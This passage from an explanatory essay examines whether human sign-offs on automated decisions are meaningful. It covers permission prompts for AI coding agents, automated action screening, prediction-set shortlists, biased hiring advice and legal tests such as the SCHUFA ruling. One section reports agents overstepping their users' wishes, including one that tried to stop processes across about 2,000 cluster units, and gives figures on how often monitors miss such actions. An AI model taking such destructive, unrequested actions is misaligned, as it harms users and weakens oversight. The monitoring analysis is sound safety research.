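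Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these remedies together, and some would be unpopular. They admit that tracking how long people spend on each review is workplace surveillance, and that staff will learn to satisfy the measure. Planted errors seem the most useful of the proposals because they measure whether people catch mistakes. The second round of Dissanayake's experiment also suggests that finding out about a miss can be good training.

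The paper also answers three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The gains in Dissanayake's second round suggest more room for adaptation than this allows, at least when people get prompt feedback. In ordinary work, a hidden defect may not surface for months.
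- **Better tools will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but point out that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor its reader, and that no screen design fixes exhaustion or bad incentives.
- **Well-aligned AI won't need oversight.** They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences may reward agreeable output over sound work.

Their third reply leaves open the more modest possibility that software could take over the part of the checking that people do worst, even if it can't replace them altogether.

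### Fewer prompts, automated screening or plan review

One response is to ask people to approve only the actions that matter, which gives them more time for each decision. A sandbox eliminates many prompts by letting the agent work freely where it can do little damage. In a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have required a prompt. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar rule for internet access, which lets the agent reach expected sites freely but requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

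Cutting the number of prompts probably isn't enough by itself. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. If fewer prompts only brought people back to that rate, they would still approve most dangerous commands. A rare prompt that explained why it had appeared might work better, as the alerts in the chess experiment did, but none of these developers has published a test of such prompts with planted commands.

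The second response is to have other software screen the actions. Of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, the automated reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three. OpenAI says the agent stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often in this mode than under manual approval. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak at Cursor, reports that the company's screening software blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. The software can read a script before deciding, which a person hurrying through prompts is unlikely to do.

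Anthropic's version, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and has since become the usual starting mode in the terminal. A person has to decide only in certain cases, such as after auto mode has blocked three actions in a row. Anthropic describes one incident in which an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

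The testers' results suggest that a person might add little to this screening. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Auto mode does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17 percent. This miss rate is partly the result of Anthropic's decision to reduce false alarms. The cautious first stage alone missed only 6.6 percent, but it blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding a second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent, so the agent's work was interrupted less often, but it let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic made this trade-off on behalf of programmers, most of whom would probably accept it.

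Nearly all these figures come from firms testing their own products. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found that auto mode missed considerably more in deliberately ambiguous scenarios than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say their screening doesn't guarantee safety, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

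The third response is to have people review the agent's plan instead of each step. The 39 percent rejection rate is the best sign that people engage with plans. A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve in language users can compare with what they want, and they see it before much work has been done. Users can also give one plan the attention they would otherwise spread over dozens of commands.

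However, a user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily caught an error, and may only have had a better idea. Anthropic hasn't published an experiment with flawed plans like the one with dangerous commands, so it's unclear whether people catch more than 13.6 percent of flawed plans. Approving a plan may also commit the user to more than it seems to, since the first option Claude Code normally offers is to approve and continue in auto mode.

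The agent may not follow the plan, either. Several developers in Dhanorkar's study judged the finished work partly by how good the plan had looked. Yet one of them had learned from experience that an agent can make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Plan review therefore needs a later check of the result against the approved plan.

Software can help with that check too, and may be needed. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues warned that agents soon produce more code than people can thoroughly review, and they recommended automated review of finished changes. Removing the prompts adds to the load. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more finished changes. If a team has ten hours a week for review, going from 40 changes to 50 cuts the time for each from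 15 minutes to 12. Within those 12 minutes, the programmer who asked for refunds would have to think of testing a charge against an equal refund, because the plan could be sensible and the commands harmless even if the code ignored refunds.

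## Experiments in which AI shortens the list of options

A programmer can read every line an agent has written, but not the designs it considered and dropped. Filtering software creates the same gap for anyone who chooses from its list. Where a case has a known right answer, a simple formula still shows whether the filter helps someone who has to choose from the list:

**success = coverage × accuracy within the list**

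Coverage is the chance that the list contains the right answer, and accuracy within the list is how often the person picks that answer when it is there. Suppose a doctor working alone makes the right diagnosis 60 percent of the time. Software then cuts twenty possible conditions to three, and with fewer to confuse, the doctor picks the right one 75 percent of the time when it is listed. The doctor does better with the software only if coverage is above 80 percent. At 95 percent coverage the doctor succeeds in 71 percent of cases, but at 75 percent coverage success falls to 56 percent.

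For 100 patients, the gains and losses look like this:

| | Coverage of 95% | Coverage of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose condition is not on the list | 5 | 25 |
| Correct diagnoses lost as a result | 3 | 15 |
| Correct diagnoses gained among the other patients | 14 | 11 |
| Net change | +11 | −4 |

The second row assumes that the doctor, working alone, would have diagnosed 60 percent of the missing cases. If doctors and software struggle with the same patients, the losses and gains both shrink, but the net change stays the same. The doctor cannot tell the two lists apart, because each offers three plausible conditions and makes the choice feel easier.

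### Lists built to contain the right answer

Conformal prediction builds lists that contain the right answer at a rate chosen in advance. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its most common form.

A hospital wants lists that include the right diagnosis 80 percent of the time. It takes nine past patients with confirmed diagnoses, none of whom were in the software's training data, and looks up the probability the software gave to each patient's true condition. Suppose these probabilities were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives a score for how poorly the software predicted the true condition, from 0.05 for the first patient to 0.90 for the last.

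To find the cut-off, the hospital adds one to the number of patients and takes 80 percent of the total, which gives eight. The eighth-lowest score, 0.70, is the cut-off. The list for a new patient then includes every condition with a score of 0.70 or less, which means every condition the software gives a probability of at least 0.30. If the software gives four conditions probabilities of 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, the doctor sees the first two. If it gives one condition 0.92, the doctor sees only that one.

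The method works because the new patient is of the same kind as the other nine. When the ten scores are ranked, the new patient's is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions, eight of which are within the cut-off. The lists contain the right answer at the chosen rate even if the software's probabilities are inaccurate, though poor software produces longer lists. A real hospital would use far more than nine patients, because the actual rate can be far from the target when the sample is small.

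The coverage rate is an average over many patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives an example in which the list contains diseases B and D at a 95 percent confidence level, and interprets this as a 95 percent probability that the patient has one of them. Hullman and colleagues warn against that reading. Coverage may be much better for some kinds of patient than for others. If 900 patients with common diseases have 99 percent coverage and 100 with rare diseases have 59 percent, overall coverage is exactly 95 percent, but the lists omit the correct disease for 41 of the 100 patients with rare diseases.

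Designers can adjust AI-generated shortlists to include the correct option more often in rare cases and less often in common ones. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated people choosing from such lists and found that one adjustment raised accuracy for the worst-served categories while lowering it only slightly for the best-served ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the rare categories are.

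### People confined to the list and people free to leave it

A doctor who gets a list of options from software can normally ignore it. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed requiring experts to choose from the list, so that they don't have to work out when to trust the software. Under this rule, experts are certain to choose wrongly whenever the list omits the right answer.

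*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,751 online participants gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs distorted with visual noise. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a bear, a bottle or a truck. Some participants had to choose from a list built by an image classifier, while others could also select "Other" and give an answer that was not on the list. People working alone were right 76.0 percent of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8 percent of the time.

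The confined participants were more accurate at every coverage setting that worked reasonably well. The researchers explain this by noting that, among people with the "Other" option, cases in which the person found a right answer missing from the list were rarer than cases in which the list contained the right answer and the person still got it wrong. This explanation is incomplete because the latter cases include people picking a wrong answer from the list, which confinement would not have prevented. The difference in accuracy doesn't depend on this explanation.

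I would be wary of applying the result to a hospital, though.

The participants saw the same photograph as the classifier, so they rarely had information it lacked. A doctor who has talked to the patient often has such information, and would lose more by being unable to choose an option outside the list. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reuses the participants' answers to study when software should show its list at all.

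In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) let all participants ignore the list. Their main experiment assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or identifying the type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. A third of the participants had no help, a third always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal lists, which were shorter when the model was more certain. Both kinds of list included the correct answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

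| Task | Average length of conformal list | Stated coverage | Answers chosen from conformal list | Answers chosen from fixed list | Model's first choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.7 | 94% | 95% | 97% | 83% |
| Emotions | 2.5 | 92% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| Names | 1.8 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 91% |

People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with fixed lists on all three tasks, including emotions, where they scored 59 percent versus 55 percent. The researchers credit the shorter lists and the fact that a list's length indicates the model's uncertainty. Participants also chose answers outside the conformal lists about as often as the stated coverage implied they should. However, the 8 percent of comments where they did so may not have been the 8 percent where the correct answer was missing from the list.

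People choosing from the model's lists were still less accurate than the model's first choice on emotions and names, by eight points on emotions. This may be partly because the researchers had hidden the model's ranking. The lists also tended to make people less accurate where the model was weak. On objects it recognised badly, such as batteries and blankets, people with its help did worse than people without any.

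### Who loses when the average improves

A filter that raises average accuracy can still make some decisions worse. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count as harm the cases a person would have got right alone but gets wrong when limited to a shortlist. In their image data, every setting that removed options caused some harm.

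They also offer a way to limit it. A hospital could record what its doctors conclude without help, then check how often a proposed list would have removed a correct conclusion. To keep this to, say, 1 percent of cases, it would lengthen the lists until they met that limit. It could do this before using the system on any patient. With a 1 percent limit, however, the most accurate lists in the experiment were too short to qualify. The estimate also assumes that anyone who finds the right answer in a long list would find it in a shorter one too, which is plausible but impossible to check directly.

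Higher coverage doesn't always make people more accurate, either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. These could be diseases with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. The doctor easily confuses the first disease with the other two, but never confuses the second with the third. Given all three, the doctor is right 49 percent of the time. If the software removes the first disease, coverage drops from 100 to 60 percent, but the doctor always identifies the other two correctly and so is right 60 percent of the time.

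The most accurate list therefore leaves out the most likely disease, and every patient who has it gets a wrong diagnosis. If that disease is the deadly one, no sensible doctor would accept the list. A designer who maximises average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which is a value judgement about which patients matter.

### The wildfire game

Unlike a dispatcher's or commander's choices, those in the photograph experiments did not affect what happened next. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-shortened lists in a game where each choice affected later turns. Its 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds in which a fire spread across a forest of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player chose one burning tile to put out.

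Software trained on 150,000 simulated games scored the burning tiles and blocked those that scored too far below the best one. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how large a gap was allowed. Near 0, players could choose only the highest-scoring tile, and at 1 they could choose any burning tile. The best results came at a setting of around 0.1, where players earned a reward 29.65 percent higher than players on their own and 2.31 percent higher than the software playing alone.

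The reward subtracts a point for each tile that catches fire. If a player alone would lose 50 tiles, these percentages mean that a player with the list would lose about 35 and the software alone would lose about 36. The software accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the person's choice saves about one more tile. That figure may be slightly too high because the researchers used the players' results to identify the best setting, although several other settings also beat the software. The software had the same map as the players, so the game didn't test what people could add if they had information the software lacked.

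These lists had no coverage guarantee, because nobody knew the right tile to put out on each turn. The researchers instead adjusted their length to get the best final score. The method can work without a right answer for each move, but it needs a score that everyone accepts. The Air Force could use it for battle plans only if commanders first agreed how many lost aircraft a destroyed target was worth.

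### Screening innovations

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. In the experiment, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

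Evaluators with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. If each rejection were final, that would remove about four more of the 48 entries before later judges saw them. Across 3,002 screening decisions, evaluators with advice were 19 percent more likely to agree with the AI, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons to the advice made evaluators more likely to follow it, most of all on subjective criteria such as quality.

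Whether the extra rejections were mistakes depends on who judges them. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched the judgement of four human experts. People with AI did better than people without it, but the AI's written reasons made it more persuasive without making decisions more accurate. Other experts might have favoured different entries. Later events won't settle whether the rejections were mistakes either, because although a weak idea that passes can fail in public, a good idea that the screeners reject may never be tried.

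*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports from mouse-tracking data that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's objective grounds for rejection overruled it more often, especially when it gave reasons. Experts and non-experts behaved alike. Written reasons may help careful readers find the AI's mistakes, or people who already doubted the AI may have spent longer reading what it wrote. In a separate experiment summarised by Science to Startup, written explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

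### Hiring with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, deliberately gave their simulated AI a racial preference, whereas nobody had made the AI in the screening experiment favour particular entrants. They asked 528 people to choose among candidates for 16 occupations, in 1,526 scenarios. Names and membership of affinity groups indicated whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers controlled the quality of the CVs.

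People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral AI advice, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. When the AI moderately favoured one group, people did too. When it was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates about 90 percent of the time. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) interprets the remaining 10 percent as a sign that people may notice the bias but don't resist it enough to cancel it out.

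These participants could still see the candidates the AI disfavoured. If the software had removed those candidates, even a reviewer who noticed the bias could not have chosen them. A single decision might also look reasonable. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply, half from each of two groups, and the software shortlists nine from one group and one from the other. Whoever the manager picks will be qualified. The bias becomes obvious only when someone compares many shortlists with the full sets of applicants they were drawn from.

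HCAMag cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring such review fall short because people could not adequately spot and correct the bias. An employer's truthful statement that a person made every final choice can still describe only the last step of the process. The same problem arose with credit scores in the EU's SCHUFA case.

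### What replaces coverage when values differ

The employer would struggle to fix this with a conformal list, because it has no record of which applicants were best to match the confirmed diagnoses the hospital used to set its cut-off. It could use its recruiters' past choices instead, but if those choices were biased, a list designed to include them 95 percent of the time would reliably reproduce the bias. Job performance would be a better standard, but the employer knows it only for the people it hired.

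The new cases also have to resemble the old ones. A list tuned on patients at a city hospital may miss more diagnoses in a rural clinic, and past battles are a poor guide when an enemy deliberately changes tactics. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that reweight old cases or move the cut-off as errors appear. Adjusting the cut-off this way still requires someone to find out the right answer eventually.

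When people want different things, the best option and coverage both depend on who is choosing. In the earlier ambulance example, three board members might apply fractions of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3 to the slowest district's response time, and so prefer Plans A, B and C respectively.

If the software may show only two plans, any pair covers two of the three members. The pairs are not equally good, though. The table shows how much worse each member's best listed plan is than their favourite, in minutes of average response time:

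| Plans shown | Member with a fraction of 0.05 | Member with 0.15 | Member with 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Of all the pairs, A and C leave the worst-off member with the smallest shortfall. Shortfall is a reasonable substitute for coverage when no answer is right for everyone, because it measures what each person loses by their own standards. Someone still has to decide whose standards to include, and a fourth member who cared only about crew rest wouldn't appear in the table.

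### Remedies for hidden filtering

The most direct remedy is to let people see some of the options the software removed. How well this works depends on what they are looking for. Suppose a planning tool shows an officer five plans out of 300, and one of the other 295 is better. If the officer reads ten of the rejected plans at random, the chance of finding the better one is about 3 percent. But if the tool has dropped every plan that involves jamming enemy radar, the officer could easily notice the pattern from those ten.

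To estimate coverage, an organisation should instead have someone consider every option in a few cases. If an officer spends 50 hours reading every plan for 20 problems and prefers a rejected plan in four of them, coverage is probably between 56 and 94 percent. That range is wide, but a test of this size would still reveal a very poor filter.

Sampling rejected options can also reveal the filter's mistakes. SocialTalent's *AI Doesn’t Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* describes a simulation in which a language model acting as a recruiter developed a bias against a group after one unlucky outcome. The article concludes that a human should make the final decision. That wouldn't help much if the model had already stopped recommending applicants from that group. Interviewing a few rejected applicants at random would help more, because the employer could find out that they were good.

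Another remedy is to state the filter's criteria. The innovation experiment suggests keeping this statement separate from any argument for the option the AI recommends, since written reasons increased agreement with the AI without improving accuracy. A board that reads "Ranked by response time, crew rest not considered" knows to ask about crew rest. Stating the criteria would not expose the hiring bias, because no vendor would list race as a criterion. To detect that bias, an employer needs to compare each group's share of the applicants with its share of the shortlist.

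Letting users change the weights goes further. A board member could raise the fraction for the slowest district and watch Plan C replace Plan A, much as a council can amend a budget. People in the photograph experiment did worse when they could leave the list, but they were overruling the software about what was in a picture, whereas a board member who changes a weight is saying what the service should aim for. Confining people to the list makes more sense for judgments like those about the photographs, provided that someone has measured coverage and people have no important information of their own.

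Changing weights takes time, so people in a hurry may rely on the first list they see. Requiring options that differ in kind, as Plans A and C do, would help them most. The software could also choose options that people are good at telling apart, which raised accuracy in the three-disease example. But someone has to define what counts as a different kind, and a careless definition will fill the list with bad plans just because they are unusual. One check is to ask people with opposing priorities to choose from the same list and see whether each finds an option they would have picked from the full set.

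## Legal and philosophical tests of a meaningful sign-off

Countries differ on whether the law treats a manager's pick from a filtered shortlist as a human decision. The leading European case is about credit scores.

### A credit score as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA sells scores that estimate how likely people are to repay, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

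Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The judges applied the three conditions in Article 22. First, there must be a decision, and they read that word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must be automated, and nobody disputed that it was. Third, it must affect the person significantly. Here the judges relied on the German court that had referred the case, which had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

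The judges also wanted to prevent companies from avoiding the rules by dividing the work. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The bank could not have explained the score either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene.

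The ruling doesn't make every score a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it depended heavily on the German court's description of what banks do. That description is hard to check, because a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether a bank's staff copied the score or read each file and agreed with it. The bank could test this by giving staff the same files with altered scores. If most of their answers change with the score, the score is determining the outcome.

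### Filters further upstream

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software rejects 900, and a manager interviews some of the other 100. No person reviewed the 900, so their rejections look like automated decisions even without the SCHUFA ruling, however careful the manager's interviews are. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example.

The SCHUFA ruling matters more when software ranks applicants without removing any. Suppose an outside vendor's program ranks all 1,000 applicants, and the manager rarely reads past the first 50. The manager has the formal authority to hire number 600, but in practice the ranking determines whose applications get read. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the vendor may have made an automated decision even though it hires nobody. The Court has not ruled on such a case, and the vendor could reply that a busy employer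 would have skipped most of the applications anyway.

Article 22 also applies only to decisions about a person that rely on that person's personal data. A planning tool that drops every option involving radar jamming may affect thousands of people without making such a decision about any of them.

### Who has to prove that the score decided

In December 2025, more than seven years after OQ's complaint, the court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA's explanation was inadequate. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, the court ordered the data protection authority to act against SCHUFA but let the authority choose how.

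A second EU ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, set the standard for an adequate explanation in February 2025. People are entitled to understand which of their data an agency used and how, but not to receive a complex formula. An agency can't refuse just by claiming a trade secret, because a court or regulator has to weigh the competing interests.

German courts disagreed about who had to show that a credit score was decisive. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a ruling in which a Bamberg court inferred this from banks' letters and from the fact that companies pay for scores. The appeal court OLG Nürnberg (2025) put the burden of proof on the person refused. Few people could meet that burden, since they can't see how a bank reaches its decisions.

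On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on when a person is entitled to an explanation of a credit score. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a man whose estimated chances of paying, all sent to the same bank, ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent without explanation. The court held that he was entitled to an explanation only if someone had relied heavily on a score to his disadvantage, but he doesn't have to prove this directly. If SCHUFA, the credit agency, sent a company a score and the company made an adverse decision at about the same time, the court presumes the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise.

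SCHUFA's side argued that banking law already requires banks to assess borrowers independently. The judges replied that such a duty doesn't show how much weight the score carries in practice. The same reply applies to any organisation that points to a policy of careful review as proof that its staff review carefully.

The court sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported, and SCHUFA called the outcome a success. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people get a full explanation only after the score has harmed them. The objection is even stronger for hidden filters, because a refused borrower at least knows they were refused, while a tenant or job applicant may never hear back.

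A new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), a technology industry association, supported the rule's aim but complained that the draft did not provide legal certainty. Bitkom also opposed a complete ban on using address data.

Austrian courts have applied the SCHUFA test to a public employment service that uses software to estimate jobseekers' prospects. The service's internal guidelines gave its advisers the final decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023) records the argument that these guidelines weren't binding and that nobody outside could check whether advisers followed them. According to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR*, a lower court nevertheless found the tool lawful in September 2025 and confirmed that advisers kept full authority to decide. An adviser with forty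 appointments in a day may never use that formal authority.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR asks whether a person took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, law enforcement and health care. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

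- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

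The weakest item on the list is awareness of automation bias. In the trial described earlier, physicians who had AI training still did worse when the AI's advice contained planted errors. The Act also sets no minimum time per case. It is arguable whether Article 14 forbids an employer from assigning 600 cases a day to a well-trained reviewer with a working override button.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. As with AI critics, a second reviewer adds less when both make the same mistakes, and a false match can fool both because it usually involves two people who look alike. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are some of the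 most likely users.

None of this binds ordinary employers or banks yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but changes agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's bans on certain practices and its duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2025, but neither creates a general duty to review individual cases. For now, Article 22 of the GDPR is therefore the main EU rule on what a sign-off has to involve.

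### Definitions in the United Kingdom and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the near-ban on automating significant decisions that Britain had inherited from the EU. Since February 2026, British organisations may generally automate such decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how much the decision relied on profiling.

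The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about it. Under the data protection regulator's established guidance on AI, a reviewer's role must be more than a "token gesture". Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and they should weigh it alongside other information.

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more exactly in its rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A human is involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have "the authority to make or change the decision". If nobody meets these conditions, the company must give notice, answer requests for information and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Companies that already use automated technology for these decisions must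 comply by 1 January 2027.

Under this definition, a person who signs batches of decisions without opening a file isn't involved. The definition is similar in this respect to California's separate law on insurers' medical decisions. It differs from the SCHUFA test because it depends on what the reviewer does rather than how much the score influences the result. A loan officer who reads the whole file and then follows the score every time would meet California's definition but might fail the SCHUFA test.

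An earlier draft of the regulator's rules was closer to the European test. It also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, giving a score as an example, but the final rules dropped this provision. The final version is easier to apply because a company can record which documents someone opened more easily than what persuaded them. It also gives companies a reason to have staff open more documents, whether or not this changes any decisions.

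### The FDA's test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a clinician could decide without the software's recommendation. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device, so its maker doesn't have to meet the FDA's device requirements. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians "independently review the basis" for a recommendation so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

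The FDA's guidance explains what a clinician needs for such a review. Developers should describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used to develop and test it, and which patients it suits. The software should also point out when a patient's data are missing or unusual. An antibiotic adviser with no record of a patient's kidney disease could then at least warn the doctor that kidney results are missing.

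Time matters more in the FDA's rules than in the others. The FDA treats software for time-critical decisions, such as an alert for a life-threatening condition, as a medical device, because a clinician in an emergency can't realistically review its reasoning. The agency's 2022 guidance listed automation bias among its concerns. Makers can still sell such alerts if they satisfy the FDA that the software is safe and effective, which makes more sense than relying on a review that clinicians don't have time to do.

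Under the 2022 guidance, software that listed several options, such as three suitable drugs, could also escape device regulation, but software that recommended only one could not. The FDA relaxed this in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Software for time-critical decisions still counts as a device.

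Under the old distinction, a developer could add two poor drugs to a good one and call the result a list. The new approach removes the incentive to add poor options, but it lets the developer make the initial judgment that no other option is appropriate. A doctor who can review the reasons for the recommended drug may still not know about an alternative that the software left out.

### Tracking and tracing

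In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test of "meaningful human control" that doesn't require anyone to approve each action. They were responding to a debate about autonomous weapons, in which governments had used the phrase (and looser ones, such as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment") without agreeing on what it meant. Their test has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

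Tracking means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The system includes the people as well as the software. Tracing means at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

The ambulance example from the beginning fails both conditions. A filter for driving time hid an ambulance that was two minutes farther away but had a cardiac specialist on board.

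A test of tracking is whether the outcome changes when a relevant fact changes. The service aims to keep patients alive, so the specialist's location should affect the dispatcher's choice. But if the specialist had been in a different hidden ambulance, or off duty, the screen would have shown the same three vehicles and the dispatcher would have sent the same one, so tracking fails however attentive the dispatcher is.

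Tracing also fails, because no single person knows enough to answer for the decision, though the dispatcher, programmer and medical director do between them. The dispatcher accepts responsibility for the choice but doesn't know what the filter removed. The programmer knows the rule but thinks of it as a technical setting. The medical director understands why a specialist matters but has never seen the rule.

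The service could repair both without changing the dispatcher's job by adding crew skills to the filter and having the medical director approve the filtering rule after seeing examples of the ambulances it removes. The system might then pass the test even if it dispatched ambulances automatically. The theory suggests that an informed sign-off on the filter can provide more control than thousands of sign-offs on its results.

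A common difficulty is that people's reasons conflict. The caller wants the specialist, while the service may want to keep that crew free for someone sicker. In later work, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci arranged reasons by how closely they relate to what the system does, from a driver's immediate intention to the values of a society. This arrangement helps describe such a conflict but doesn't settle whose reasons should prevail. The test also sets no threshold for passing, and no filter can respond to every relevant fact. The test is better suited to finding what a sign-off fails to control than to deciding a lawsuit.

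### Green's critique and the moral crumple zone

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence shows people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty tool by adding a reviewer, and the tool then goes into use with faults the reviewer doesn't catch.

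The design of the rules gives this argument some support:

| Rule | What the person must do or be able to do | Effect of meeting the test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Decide without drawing strongly on the score | Limits on automated decisions don't apply |
| UK Act of 2025 | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Safeguards for automated decisions don't apply |
| California's rules | Interpret and review the output, with authority to change the result | Duties on notice, information and opting out don't apply |
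| FDA guidance | Review the basis of a recommendation independently | Software can avoid device regulation |
| AI Act Article 14 | Understand, override and stop the system | None, because oversight is itself the duty |

In four of the five cases, an organisation that adds a person can escape other obligations. If the person contributes little, the public loses the other safeguards and gets almost nothing in return.

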